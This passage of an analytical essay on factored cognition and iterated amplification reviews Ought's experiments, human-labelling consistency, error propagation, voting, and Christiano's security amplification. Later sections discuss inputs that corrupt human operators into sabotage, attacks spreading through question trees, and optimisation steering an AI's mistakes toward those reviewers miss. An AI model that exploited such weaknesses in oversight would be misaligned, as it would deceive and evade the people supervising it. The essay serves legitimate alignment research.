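In Saunders's manual scenario, Alice's team has to know the range of outputs Bob will produce and have a reason to expect him to stay within it. H′ predicts Bob's output for one input at a time. If it is accurate, the team can find out what Bob would do with a given question before he sees it, without knowing why he would do it.

Even so, forecasts would help with testing. H′ can produce the 27 million outputs needed to test a large tree, which would otherwise take about 4,000 person-years of Bob's time. If each person could judge 200,000 outputs a year, checking them all would take about 135 person-years. Since X learns from H′, the failure rate of H′ is the one that matters for the finished system. The team would still need judges who can recognise an unacceptable output, and each update would change H′ slightly, so earlier test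 results might no longer apply.

However, we no longer learn much about people from this kind of testing, because a tree of H′s, unlike HCH, consists of copies of a neural network that agrees with a human on the cases someone has compared. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) makes the related point that existing benchmarks mainly show that twins can predict survey answers, which leaves open whether researchers can use twins in place of people.

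Psychologists disagree about how much a predictor like Centaur explains. Binz and colleagues present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) replies that it is a model of behaviour without cognition, because it contains no explicit mechanism and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise questions whether similar behaviour is good evidence of a similar mechanism. The objection matters in practice for Alice's team because, if H′ gets the right outputs by a different process from Bob's, its outputs may differ from his on exactly the unusual inputs where the team can't compare them.

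A predictor can still help people find an explanation. In a case study by Binz and colleagues, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts, some more reliable than others. A language model generated a readable rule for how people decide, which switched between two simple strategies. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not. In many of these, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the switch with a weighted average of the two strategies. The new rule was still readable and predicted choices as well as Centaur.

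Alice's team could use H′ in the same way. Where H′ predicts Bob and the manual doesn't, Bob is following some habit that the manual leaves out, perhaps his unnoticed harshness towards industry-funded studies. The team could then describe the habit and decide whether to keep it. This would recover some of the knowledge that people can use but not state, which Dai doubted designers could get by asking. The method worked for a choice between two products, where a short rule was enough, but a rule for how someone splits an unfamiliar question might be far too long for anyone to check.

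## What experiments with people doing split tasks have found

Surveys and psychology experiments offer only indirect evidence about operators, because their participants don't split questions. Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments that Ought ran between 2018 and early 2020.

In most of these experiments, Ought recorded whether a group got the right answer. That is little evidence of whether an operator is predictable, since a group can reach the right answer by a different route each time, and identical operators can all fail. A test of predictability has to measure whether an operator repeats their own output on the same task, whether different operators produce the same output, or how well someone can forecast an output. The table sorts the results by what the person was doing. Some come from people who label data for machine learning and never split a question.

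| Kind of step | Same person, second time | Different people, same input | Forecast beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing subquestions | No direct data; one reader cut up texts fairly consistently | No data | An early language model matched 15% of steps |
| Answering the simplest questions | High in one rating task, low in one labelling task | From wide disagreement to over 90% agreement | Two researchers did about as well as simple models |
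| Combining answers | No data | Wide disagreement about claims in film reviews | No data |

### Choosing subquestions

In late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with Mosaic, a web app for building trees of questions and subquestions. Each session had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. Six sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university admission test. People usually had 90 seconds for each workspace. One person can answer such a question in five to ten minutes. The groups needed at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few, though Ought believed they could have solved many or all of them with more time.

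These sessions tested whether groups could solve the questions, but they also produced some evidence about interchangeability. Participants disagreed about procedure, for example about whether someone who can't make good use of their remaining time should use it anyway or return it. They collected proposed norms in a shared document, but by the end of the year they didn't consistently endorse or follow them. Alice's team would have to settle many such points in its manual. But Ought had told participants to do whatever they liked within the app's limits, so the sessions don't show how people behave when trained to follow fixed rules.

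A second experiment, Relay, put less structure on the work. Ben Goldhaber, who ran it for Ought, gave programmers mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each player had ten minutes, then left their notes and code for the next player. The players took 281 turns on 40 problems, about 47 hours of work, and solved four. Fifteen of the problems had fewer than five turns, so some failures show only that nobody continued the work. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem, and one wrong line of code went uncorrected to the end.

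Goldhaber later said it was unclear whether the groups struggled because of the problems, the make-up of the teams, the software or something else. Players also differed greatly in skill, and some couldn't have solved the puzzles alone. Relay's results therefore show only whether groups solved the task, not why they failed. It is also hard to measure the players' interchangeability from the records, because two people's next steps are comparable only if they start from the same page, and players usually inherited different ones.

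One player's recollections suggest when an operator might be easier to predict. Sometimes he opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and needed all ten minutes to read it. He made the most progress when someone had left a note describing a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. A competent programmer's next step is fairly easy to guess from such a note. But someone had to choose that job, and designers most need to predict that choice.

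In 2019, the experiments changed from answering questions to judging answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a game in which two experts read a music review and answered a question about it. One expert was honest and the other tried to mislead a judge, who had not read the review and had to choose between their answers. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Each question started a new game in which another judge had to choose between the experts' replies.

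Ought expected players to discover good ways of choosing questions as they tried to win. Some interesting tactics appeared, but many worked only for this particular game. One tree ran for over two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments by 22 people, but didn't produce an answer. Ought concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, would have to work intensively on strategies. It planned to have its own staff write the strategies and participants carry them out, beginning with single-layer trees. This is close to the human with a manual proposed by Saunders, who had joined Ought a few months earlier.

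Christiano and Saunders suggested one such strategy, in which the judge always starts by asking the experts how to choose between their answers, and then follows the method they recommend. The designers would know the judge's first question but not what the judge did next, because that would depend on advice from two experts, one of them hostile. Ought thought that none of the strategies it had seen was enough on its own.

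These failures are weaker evidence against splitting than they look. In a later online discussion, one participant pointed out that Ought had mostly tried things whose success would support a safety argument, rather than things whose failure would refute the idea. The same participant didn't expect a small number of people to solve very hard problems this way without additional tricks, such as automating some of the splitting.

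The closest thing to a forecast of how people split questions comes from a small side project in which people broke down estimation questions such as "How many cells are in an adult Paedophryne amauensis frog?" The subquestions here are the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells, and the answer is the first divided by the second. Ought trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on such examples, and its predictions matched the human steps 15 per cent of the time on new questions. A current model would probably do much better. But nobody reported how often a person would repeat their own steps, so we can't tell how much room there was for improvement. If people repeated a step exactly only 30 per cent of the time, for instance, even the best possible predictor would be right at most √0.3, or about 55 per cent, of the time.

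Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012) built Turkomatic, a system in which paid online workers both split a complex task into parts and solved the parts. The person requesting the work could watch the plan develop and change it. In two evaluations, workers who planned without supervision were partly successful, and the results were substantially better when the requester intervened. According to notes on the paper from the learning site 1Cademy, planning succeeded on an interesting range of tasks when the workers were more knowledgeable and the requester made live edits. These findings concern the quality of the work, and nobody compared one worker's plan with another's. They are still discouraging for the idea of training ordinary workers and then leaving them alone, because much of the improvement came from someone correcting the plan during the work.

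In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI avoided the difficulty by letting a program split the task. They trained GPT-3 to summarise novels. A fixed algorithm cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and repeated this until it had a summary of the whole book. Wu and colleagues describe this as a version of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition. Splitting the task, which is one part of the operator's job, was now done by a function that anyone could read.

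The fixed rule had drawbacks. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. The summaries also varied significantly with the exact cuts, which the algorithm chose partly at random, even when the model was set to give its most likely output every time. An operator who splits a task slightly differently on two occasions could therefore get noticeably different answers, although Wu and colleagues don't report whether the quality changed as well.

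How consistently does one person divide up the same material? Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, followed one expert reader of three Sumerian myths. The reader cut each myth into segments and gave every segment one of seven functions, such as "exchange" or "negotiation", then did it twice more, with between five weeks and ten months separating the attempts. Shvets measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for matches that happen by luck:

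κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Depending on the myth, the reader's κ was between 0.47 and 0.73 for where segments began and only between 0.17 and 0.29 for what they were.

If operators behaved in the same way, H would divide the caffeine review into much the same parts each time but ask different questions about them. One person and three texts are weak evidence for this, and myths have no right answer. The reader had invented the seven functions, so unfamiliarity can't explain why the labels were inconsistent. But the scheme only named the functions, and a manual with definitions and examples might have made the labels more consistent.

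The changes weren't random. In one myth, the reader began the same function exactly one step earlier or later 30 times, compared with 12 expected by chance. Shvets designed the test for this after noticing the pattern. An operator who drifted like this would not fit the stochastic model well, which treats each output as an independent draw.

### Answering the simplest questions

The best direct evidence about interchangeability comes from the last of these experiments. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge a claim about a film review without reading the review. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations as evidence against each step. Each judge then saw a single step. Some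 judges estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations, and others estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true.

At least four people judged every step, and the 207 steps in the larger trees had an average of 7.5 judges each. The purpose was to see whether this could separate true claims from false ones, but giving the same input to several people also tests whether they are interchangeable. These judges weren't, since their estimates for the same step varied widely, except for some true claims that seemed obvious to everyone. Ought released all 2,722 estimates, so anyone could still calculate an exact rate of agreement.

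The result for a whole tree depended heavily on how the researchers combined the estimates. They chose a percentile of the judges' estimates for each step and accepted the main claim only if that figure was above a threshold at every step. Three of the settings gave these results for the 49 larger trees:

| Percentile of judges' estimates | Threshold | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 67% |
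| 25th | 50% | 59% |
| 50th | 75% | 55% |

Since 25 of the 49 claims were false, rejecting every claim would have scored 51 per cent. The setting that Ought chose after seeing the data, for its low rate of false acceptances, scored 69 per cent. It used the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23 per cent, so in effect one very doubtful judge at one step could reject the whole tree. Under such a rule, the outcome depends on which judges are in the pool and how many of them judge each step, and that number varied. The evidence still helped the judges, who did no better than chance when they saw only the main claim, guessing correctly for 20 of 51 trees.

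Ought took the disagreement as a sign that the task wasn't clear enough and suggested starting with something easier, such as arguments about arithmetic. Some of the disagreement may also have arisen because the judges could see so little of the review. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The critic meant immature adults, and mentioned in the review that one was a college graduate, but a judge with 200 characters of quotations had to guess. A low-bandwidth operator would constantly be missing context like this, and different people may guess differently.

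Disagreement between judges could mean that each person has a settled view, or that everyone wavers. Ought didn't report asking anyone the same question twice, which would help to tell these apart. In a similar task in the 2023 study *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation*, people decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They could choose several labels if they were unsure, but in 83 per cent of responses they chose only one. Much of the variation came from differences between people. This suggests that people have settled views but doesn't establish it, because the same person could confidently give a different answer a month later.

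Researchers rarely check whether people give the same answer when asked the same question twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers should report how well annotators agree with themselves as well as with one another. The existing results are mixed. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI-written responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. All the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals, but this is a generous standard, since two ratings picked at random from five options would meet it 52 per cent of the time. Two people rating the same pairs agreed less closely, with average rank correlations of 0.69 for similarity of form and 0.45 for similarity of meaning, where 1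 would mean the same ranking.

Labelling hate speech seems to be a harder case than rating similarity. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) write in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* that human judgements are rarely consistent over time and that hate speech labels depend on people's emotional and moral reactions. An operator deciding what a user would want may be doing something closer to labelling hate speech than to rating similarity.

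There is even less evidence about free text. Wu and colleagues briefly asked people to summarise the same passage several times at different lengths, but stopped because the summaries were generally quite similar. This similarity mildly supports treating a writer as a function, but the writers could remember what they had just written.

Memory also affected both projects in less obvious ways, so the input x sometimes included more than the text on the page. Wu and colleagues usually had people do a series of neighbouring passages in one sitting to save time, so a person knew more about the story than the model did at the same step. Ought tried not to give one judge several steps of the same tree and dropped the judgements of people who reported that an earlier step had influenced them, but its pool of judges was too small to avoid the problem altogether.

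In 2018, researchers also tried to forecast people's answers by hand, as Alice's team would have to do. Ought and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had asked people how likely statements about politics and rough numerical estimates were to be true, and people answered several times, with longer to think each time. Two of the researchers then tried to predict the slow answers from the other answers available to their models. They found it very hard and did about as well as simple predictive models. The dataset had known problems, and neither researcher was forecasting how someone would apply a manual, so this is only weak evidence that designers can't predict operators.

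People agree much more when a task has clear categories and they have been prepared for it. Three projects report how often annotators gave the same label before anyone resolved their disagreements. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), annotators with written guidelines decided whether a research idea was specific enough to implement. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), annotators took papers on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents and labelled the kind of outcome each paper had measured. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), an expert and two trained raters scored the relevance of engineering documents from 0 to 2.

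| Project | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| *IdeaAMBIG*, real ideas | 92.0% | 0.84 |
| *IdeaAMBIG*, synthetic ideas | 96.0% | 0.92 |
| *Protection Is Not One Event* | 89.8% | 0.87 |
| *BLUEPRINT*, three pairs of raters | 72.8–77.2% | 0.36–0.51 |

The last row shows why raw agreement can mislead. Two of the *BLUEPRINT* raters agreed on 72.8 per cent of items, but their κ of 0.36 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on nearly 60 per cent. The question "How relevant is this?" leaves more to personal judgement than asking whether a specification has a particular gap. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the guidelines, because none includes a group that worked without them.

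All of these people were choosing from short lists, whereas H writes sentences. *Protection Is Not One Event* also had fifteen fields for free text and source locations, with a nominal κ of 1.00. But the annotators had agreed on the wording together, so this figure can't show whether they would have written the same thing separately.

The same project gives an approximate error rate for people applying a set scheme. Before the main work, its 32 annotators took a 100-item test with a pass mark of 95 per cent. They scored between 95 and 98, with a median of 97. At three errors in a hundred, the tree of 88,573 nodes would contain about 2,700 wrong answers. The earlier target for such a tree was a failure rate of one in nine million. The comparison is rough, because many wrong labels would do no harm and a labelling mistake isn't the same as an incorrigible output. But the gap is too large for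 designers to close just by choosing careful people.

Having several people do each step would help, and Ought planned to use voting for this reason, after finding that even skilled, well-trained participants made avoidable mistakes. Vaughan (2018), in *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, describes how researchers usually combine labels from online workers. The standard model, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, gives each worker i a fixed set of probabilities

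πᵢ(l | t),

where l is the label the worker gives and t is the true one. A worker might call a flawed study "flawed" 90 per cent of the time and "sound" 10 per cent of the time, whichever flawed study it is. An algorithm starts from the majority label for each item, uses those labels to estimate each worker's probabilities, uses the probabilities to improve the labels, and repeats.

This treats every worker as a stochastic function whose output depends only on the true label, not on the details of the input, so it is simpler than the models of H discussed earlier. It works fairly well in practice for simple labels, and Vaughan cites a comparison of 17 related algorithms in which the original was quite robust across datasets. But it only has to recover the right label from many people's answers, which doesn't require predicting any one person accurately. Vaughan also warns that many online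 workers belong to networks in which they communicate with one another.

### Combining answers

Each of the larger film-review trees had one step where a judge had to combine subclaims into a verdict on the main claim, and estimates varied widely at this step too. Ought describes a claim that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the film made political statements and the reviewer was excited that it was spreading. No subclaim showed that the reviewer was excited about the political statements, and the reviewer was in fact pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed this gap, and nobody could explain it in a rebuttal because rebuttals had to consist of quotations. Under one setting, nine false claims passed, and judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them.

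Instructions for noticing what is missing may be harder to write than instructions for checking what is present. Even with an instruction such as "make sure the subclaims establish every part of the claim", the judge still has to see that "political statement" is a separate part.

The book project gives evidence on how combining depends on the quality of the replies. For the final evaluation, two people read each book in full and rated the models' summaries. They agreed on which of two summaries was better nearly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. During training, by contrast, people working higher in the tree saw only summaries of the parts. Wu and colleagues found that these people agreed with one another less when they judged those summaries to be less coherent.

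Whether operators are interchangeable therefore depends partly on the assistant. Two operators with the same manual might respond alike to clear replies from a well-trained X and quite differently to muddled replies from an early one. Operators may become easier to predict as training goes on, but a test with good replies would overstate how alike they were at the start. Wu and colleagues dealt with a related problem by training mainly on the lowest level first and moving up once the summaries there looked reasonable.

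Their instructions also left some room for judgement. A good summary had to cover what was important, be accurate and be coherent. Mainly at the higher levels, it was also supposed to describe larger themes instead of listing events, and people were to decide for themselves how much this mattered. In the notation used for Bob's manual, M(x) was wide on exactly the steps where answers are combined.

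Because each step was judged separately, people also rated a summary only against the text the model was given, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary could score well. Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than any of the separate tasks because errors from every level had built up. The bottom-up safety argument therefore can't define G(x) as just the set of outputs that look good given x. An acceptable operator also has to catch or contain bad replies from lower levels, and a person who sees only those replies may be unable to do this.

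None of these projects gave the same person the same set of replies twice and compared the answers. Ought had hoped to continue with much deeper trees, but the next resources on its *Factored Cognition* page, from September 2022, are a library and a tutorial for building programs from language model calls.

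## Random slips, shared mistakes and inputs that corrupt the human

The deeper trees that Ought hoped to try would have given operators many more chances to depart from what the designers expect. Suppose every operator above the bottom level asks four subquestions, and there are six levels below the root. The tree then has

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,461

nodes. If each operator independently slips once in 1,000 tasks, the chance that nobody slips is 0.999⁵⁴⁶¹, or about 0.4 per cent. About 99.6 per cent of trees therefore contain at least one slip, and the average tree contains between five and six. Designers who model the operator as a function can't assume that a whole tree will follow it. They need to know what a slip does to the final answer and whether slips tend to coincide.

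### How slips pass up the tree

The effect of a slip depends largely on how the operator above combines the replies. Suppose an operator asks whether each of four caffeine studies is sound and accepts a conclusion only if all four are. One wrong reply can then change that operator's answer, and if every operator works this way, a slip anywhere in the tree may make the final answer wrong.

Suppose instead that an operator's answer changes only if at least two of the four replies are wrong. There are six pairs of replies, so if each reply is independently wrong with probability e, the operator above gives a wrong answer with a probability of about

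0.001 + 6e²,

where 0.001 is the chance that this operator slips too. At the bottom level e is 0.001, which gives 0.001006 one level up, and the figure hardly changes from there to the root. The top answer is wrong only about once in 1,000 times, although nearly every tree contains a slip. Almost all the remaining risk comes from the operator at the root, because nobody stands above them to absorb the error.

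This result relies heavily on the errors being independent. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defines stability for the worst case. A rule for combining replies is ρ-stable if, whenever each reply is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors coincide in the most damaging way. The rule that needs all four replies has ρ = 4. The rule that tolerates one wrong reply has ρ = 2, since the errors might always come in pairs. Adding up the contributions from every level gives the following chances of a wrong answer at the top.

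| How operators combine four replies | Slips are independent | Slips coincide in the worst way |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong reply can change the answer | Up to 99.6% | No useful limit |
| It takes two wrong replies to change the answer | About 0.1% | At most (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64) × 0.001 = 12.7% |

Conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence tend to be stable. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, critics could discredit up to a sixth of all the studies without removing the majority. ρ is then 4, however many studies there are. By contrast, a proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100.

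These figures are about wrong answers, but an operator who stops cooperating could do more damage. They could word a reply to mislead whoever reads it, and three sound replies alongside it might not prevent this. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If each node took a day of his time, about one tree in 183 would include such a day.

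### Voting, and the errors it can't remove

Splitting a task among more operators makes a system more capable but can make it less reliable. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of an AI system that misbehaves 1 per cent of the time. If one failure spoils the result, a task that takes ten decisions fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. Christiano proposes countering this with reliability amplification, which combines several copies of a mostly reliable agent into a more reliable group.

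In his simplest version, three copies discuss a question and each proposes an answer. They then vote for all the proposals they approve of, and the system picks at random among the most popular. He treats each copy as a benign agent with probability 1 − ε and a hostile one with probability ε, whatever the input. Two hostile copies can win the vote, but with an independent failure rate of 1 per cent this happens with probability

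3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03 per cent. To reach this figure, the two sound copies must always recognise each other's answers as sound. Christiano needs them only to do better than chance, which would bring a smaller improvement.

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 follows the same logic. As Shapley and Grofman state it in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, if equally competent voters decide independently and each is right more often than not, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Copies of one operator are equally competent by construction, but they may be far from independent.

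Suppose that all copies share one error in ten. On 0.1 per cent of questions everybody is wrong, and the other errors remain independent.

| Number of voters | Majority wrong if all errors are independent | Majority wrong if copies share one error in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| Very many | Practically 0 | 0.1% |

Voting cannot reduce the error rate below 0.1 per cent, the slip rate that the 5,461-node tree started with. If shared errors occur independently across questions, 99.6 per cent of such trees will still contain at least one shared error, even with a thousand voters at every node.

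Predictability makes voting less useful. If H is a deterministic function, three copies of H always agree, so voting can't correct any errors. For a stochastic H, let e(x) be the chance of an error on input x. One operator might have an e(x) of 1 per cent on every question, while another is always wrong on one question in a hundred and never on the rest. Both have the same average error rate, and the second is perfectly self-consistent, but voting removes almost all of the first operator's errors and none of the second's. Where e(x) is above one half, voting raises the error rate, for example from 60 per cent to 65 per cent with three voters. A reader of Christiano's proposal raised this problem and asked why failures would be independent of the input.

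Using different people instead of copies should reduce shared errors, but training them all with one manual may bring some back, since everyone who follows a bad rule makes the same mistake. Copies of an AI model probably share even more errors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI outputs may be more strongly correlated than human ones because the systems share weights, data and training. They are discussing AI agents that do safety research, and they present this as a likely problem, not a measurement. In the online version, they add that existing methods of splitting and debating tasks have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

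Free-form answers also make voting harder, because three operators with the same plan may word it in three ways, and each wording then gets one vote. Christiano gives an extreme case in which each copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies with good answers can't recognise one another's as good, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1 per cent. Approval voting helps if operators can judge answers they wouldn't have given.

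Voting on a series of steps is harder still. If three operators each have a different plan, choosing one operator's first step effectively commits the group to that operator's plan. The other two can take over after a failure only if the group has written down a shared plan that all three understand.

Votes also use up time that the operators could have spent on the question. Suppose a round of splitting adds capability Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while a round of voting costs capability Δ and divides the failure rate by R. Alternating between them can improve both capability and reliability only if

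Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

In CeSIA's example, R′ is nearly 10 and a vote among three independent copies has an R of about 34. One vote therefore makes up for roughly one and a half rounds of splitting. Christiano finds it quite plausible, though not certain, that some procedure meets the condition. But as errors become mostly shared, R falls towards 1 and log R towards 0, and the condition becomes impossible to meet.

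Training X on many answers averages out random errors, much as voting does. An image classifier can learn to recognise handwritten digits even if there are twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any wrong one. One independent researcher added failures to the operator in a small version of the 2018 experiments and found that X became more reliable than the composite it learned from. This is encouraging, but the model was tiny, the tasks were easy, and the researcher learned little else from the runs. If H makes the same mistake every time a question comes up, however, X learns the mistake as the right answer.

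### Attacks

An attack, in Christiano's sense, is an input that makes an operator stop cooperating whenever they see it, such as a clever argument that convinces them to sabotage the group. If ten copies of the same person read the argument, all ten stop cooperating. In the notation above, e(x) is 1 for this input, even if e is close to zero for every question anyone has tried.

Attacks may also spread, because a corrupted operator could try to pass the same input on to others, as Saunders describes in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. With more operators, it is more likely that one becomes corrupted by chance, and an adversary could also hide the attack in the original question. A wrong date from the bottom level affects the top answer only if six readers all miss it, whereas an attack could corrupt each of those readers in turn.

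Christiano's proposed defence, security amplification, aims to make a group harder to attack than any of its members. The argument goes like this.

1. Define a measure of how complex a question is. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one operator.
2. Split every question into simpler ones until the pieces reach a level k⁰, below which they don't split any further.
3. If k⁰ is lower than kᴬ, operators can split a dangerous question into pieces that are all too simple to contain an attack.
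4. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on one operator. Build a group out of such groups, and repeat until no adversary could find an attack.

The operators have to split a question without reading it, so they use meta-execution, in which they pass along labels for the parts. Christiano would still have to show that splitting always makes questions simpler, that questions below k⁰ are safe, and that corrigible members form a corrigible group.

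A predictable operator could be at a disadvantage here. Suppose some unusual phrase corrupts anyone who reads it, and H doesn't know which phrase it is. If H always words things the same way, an adversary who knows H's habits may be able to find an input that leads H to write that phrase to another operator. Christiano suggests that operators choose their words partly at random, so that nobody can force a particular unusual phrase with high probability. H would then be a stochastic function. The designers could still study its distribution, but neither they nor the adversary could know the next output in advance.

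Even if each input is safe, the tree as a whole might not be. In an online discussion of meta-execution, one participant compared the problem to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker runs fragments of a program's own code in an order its programmers never intended. Similarly, operators who can together carry out any computation might carry out one that an adversary has described in the question, even though no single operator reads anything harmful. Designers who checked every entry in a lookup table could miss this, because the fault would lie in how the entries are combined.

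Saunders mentions another route that Christiano considers possible, in which operators would read freely and remain vulnerable, and the developers would train the final X with methods aimed at its worst-case behaviour. Saunders also suggests that high-bandwidth operators might serve as a stopgap for limited tasks, if designers could tell how far such a system can grow before it fails.

### Measuring complexity and searching for attacks

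Christiano's measure of complexity is the one from the Great Depression example, k(Q) = −log μ(Q), which counts rarer questions as more complex. With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 10⁸ tries has a complexity of about 27 bits, and one that comes up once in 10³⁰ tries has about 100. These are the levels at which he feels fairly safe and unsafe. A subquestion counts as simpler the more parents it could have come from. Suppose that M equally likely questions could lead to the subquestion Q′, and each has N subquestions. Christiano's bound then becomes

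k(Q′) ≤ k(Q) − log₂(M / 2N).

With N = 16, a subquestion with 1,024 possible parents is at least 5 bits simpler than its parent. If every split achieved that, 15 levels would be enough to get from 100 bits to below 27. With 32 possible parents, the bound does not guarantee any reduction, and with only one, the subquestion could be up to 5 bits more complex than its parent. An operator who copies details that identify the parent question leaves fewer possible parents, and so loses the protection that splitting is supposed to provide.

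Christiano suspects that a better measure would require the links between subquestions and questions to form a small-set expander, meaning roughly that any small group of subquestions connects to a much larger group of questions. He invited others to take up the analysis. A reader who later searched LessWrong, which hosted many of these discussions, found one passing reference to security amplification or meta-execution in the previous three years.

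The claim that simple questions are safe is easier to check. Christiano proposes searching for attacks among 100 million random questions. Ten people writing these by hand would need 50 years at the rate he assumes. But one idea can yield many questions, and he guesses that people looking for promising candidates would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. If he is right, 100,000 to 10 million chosen questions would be as informative as the random search, and one person could write them in six months to 50 years. Red teams, which look for a system's weaknesses, could do this while collecting training data.

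He imagines a thoughtful operator who knows about all the dangers anyone has thought of. He would be surprised if the search found an attack on such a person, and he expects the designers could strengthen the operator if it did. These are intuitions about one type of person, and the red team may struggle to recognise an attack that works on them too, even if it is obvious in hindsight.

If the designers tested 100 million random questions and found no attack, they could be 95 per cent confident that attacks make up less than about 3 in 10⁸ of the questions that the random process produces. In a tree of 5,461 nodes with inputs from the same process, the chance of meeting an attack would be below about 0.02 per cent. This bound would not apply to a real tree, because its inputs come from a different source.

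### When the assistant changes the questions

H's inputs include X's replies, so their distribution changes as X learns. Christiano defines the complexity of the new distribution, η, as the largest value of log(η(Q) / μ(Q)) over all questions Q, where μ is the original distribution. At 6 bits, attacks can be at most 64 times as common as before, and the limit for the whole tree rises from 0.02 per cent to about 1 per cent. At 20 bits, the limit is 3 per cent for each node, which gives no assurance for a tree of this size.

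X can cause such a shift without any pressure to mislead H. As X's replies become long, technical and almost always right, H might start to skim them. This can happen even if H's distribution P(· | x) stays the same throughout, because the inputs are new.

The shift is more dangerous if developers reward X for answers that H approves of. Suppose X makes 100 kinds of mistake and H notices 95 of them. Training removes those 95 because H marks them down. X now makes far fewer mistakes, but H notices none of those that remain, so the 95 per cent catch rate measured before training no longer applies. Bowkis and colleagues expect this effect in AI-generated safety research. They argue that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that many of these won't resemble human mistakes.

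Low-bandwidth oversight restricts H to a finite set of inputs. If the designers have checked H's response to every input in that set, X can change how often each one comes up but can't introduce a new one. High-bandwidth oversight lacks this protection, so the designers have to rely on H behaving equally well on inputs unlike any they have tested.

### Recent work on systematic human error

Most recent work on this problem concerns scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully judge. The UK government's AI Security Institute describes the idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones on which people's judgement is reliable. People who make systematic errors would undermine such methods even if their judgements were perfectly predictable.

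*Confirmation Bias* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reanalysed earlier positive results for these methods. It found that the human evaluators had knowledge that the AI models lacked, which probably contributed to the methods' success. This advantage shrinks as models become more capable, so an operator who reliably catches a weak assistant's errors by knowing more than it does may be much less reliable with a stronger one.

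*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes a strong assumption about the human and a weaker one about the AI systems. It addresses obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest system splits an easy question into hard claims so that everyone knows one of them is false but nobody can tell which. In the protocol, an AI system called the prover splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it disputes, and the process repeats. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither system can tell which, the estimator can give each a 10 per cent chance of being false, so the prover gains little by disputing any one of them.

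The human judges only the last small question, and the proof allows the estimator to be uncertain but assumes the human's answer is a fixed and correct yes or no. Stability limits how much the estimator's errors grow as they pass from subclaims to the main claim. A sound argument that isn't stable may lose, so the protocol errs on the side of rejecting claims. The first version of the main theorem contained an error because it defined stability by conditional probabilities. The corrected version uses the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that later protocols will reduce the effect of systematic human errors.

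Irving (2025), one of the researchers behind that protocol, addresses those errors in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He models the human as a stochastic function. The system can overcome random noise by repeating a question, but it has to ask different questions to get around a systematic error. Irving assumes that the human is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution, and that nobody knows which ones.

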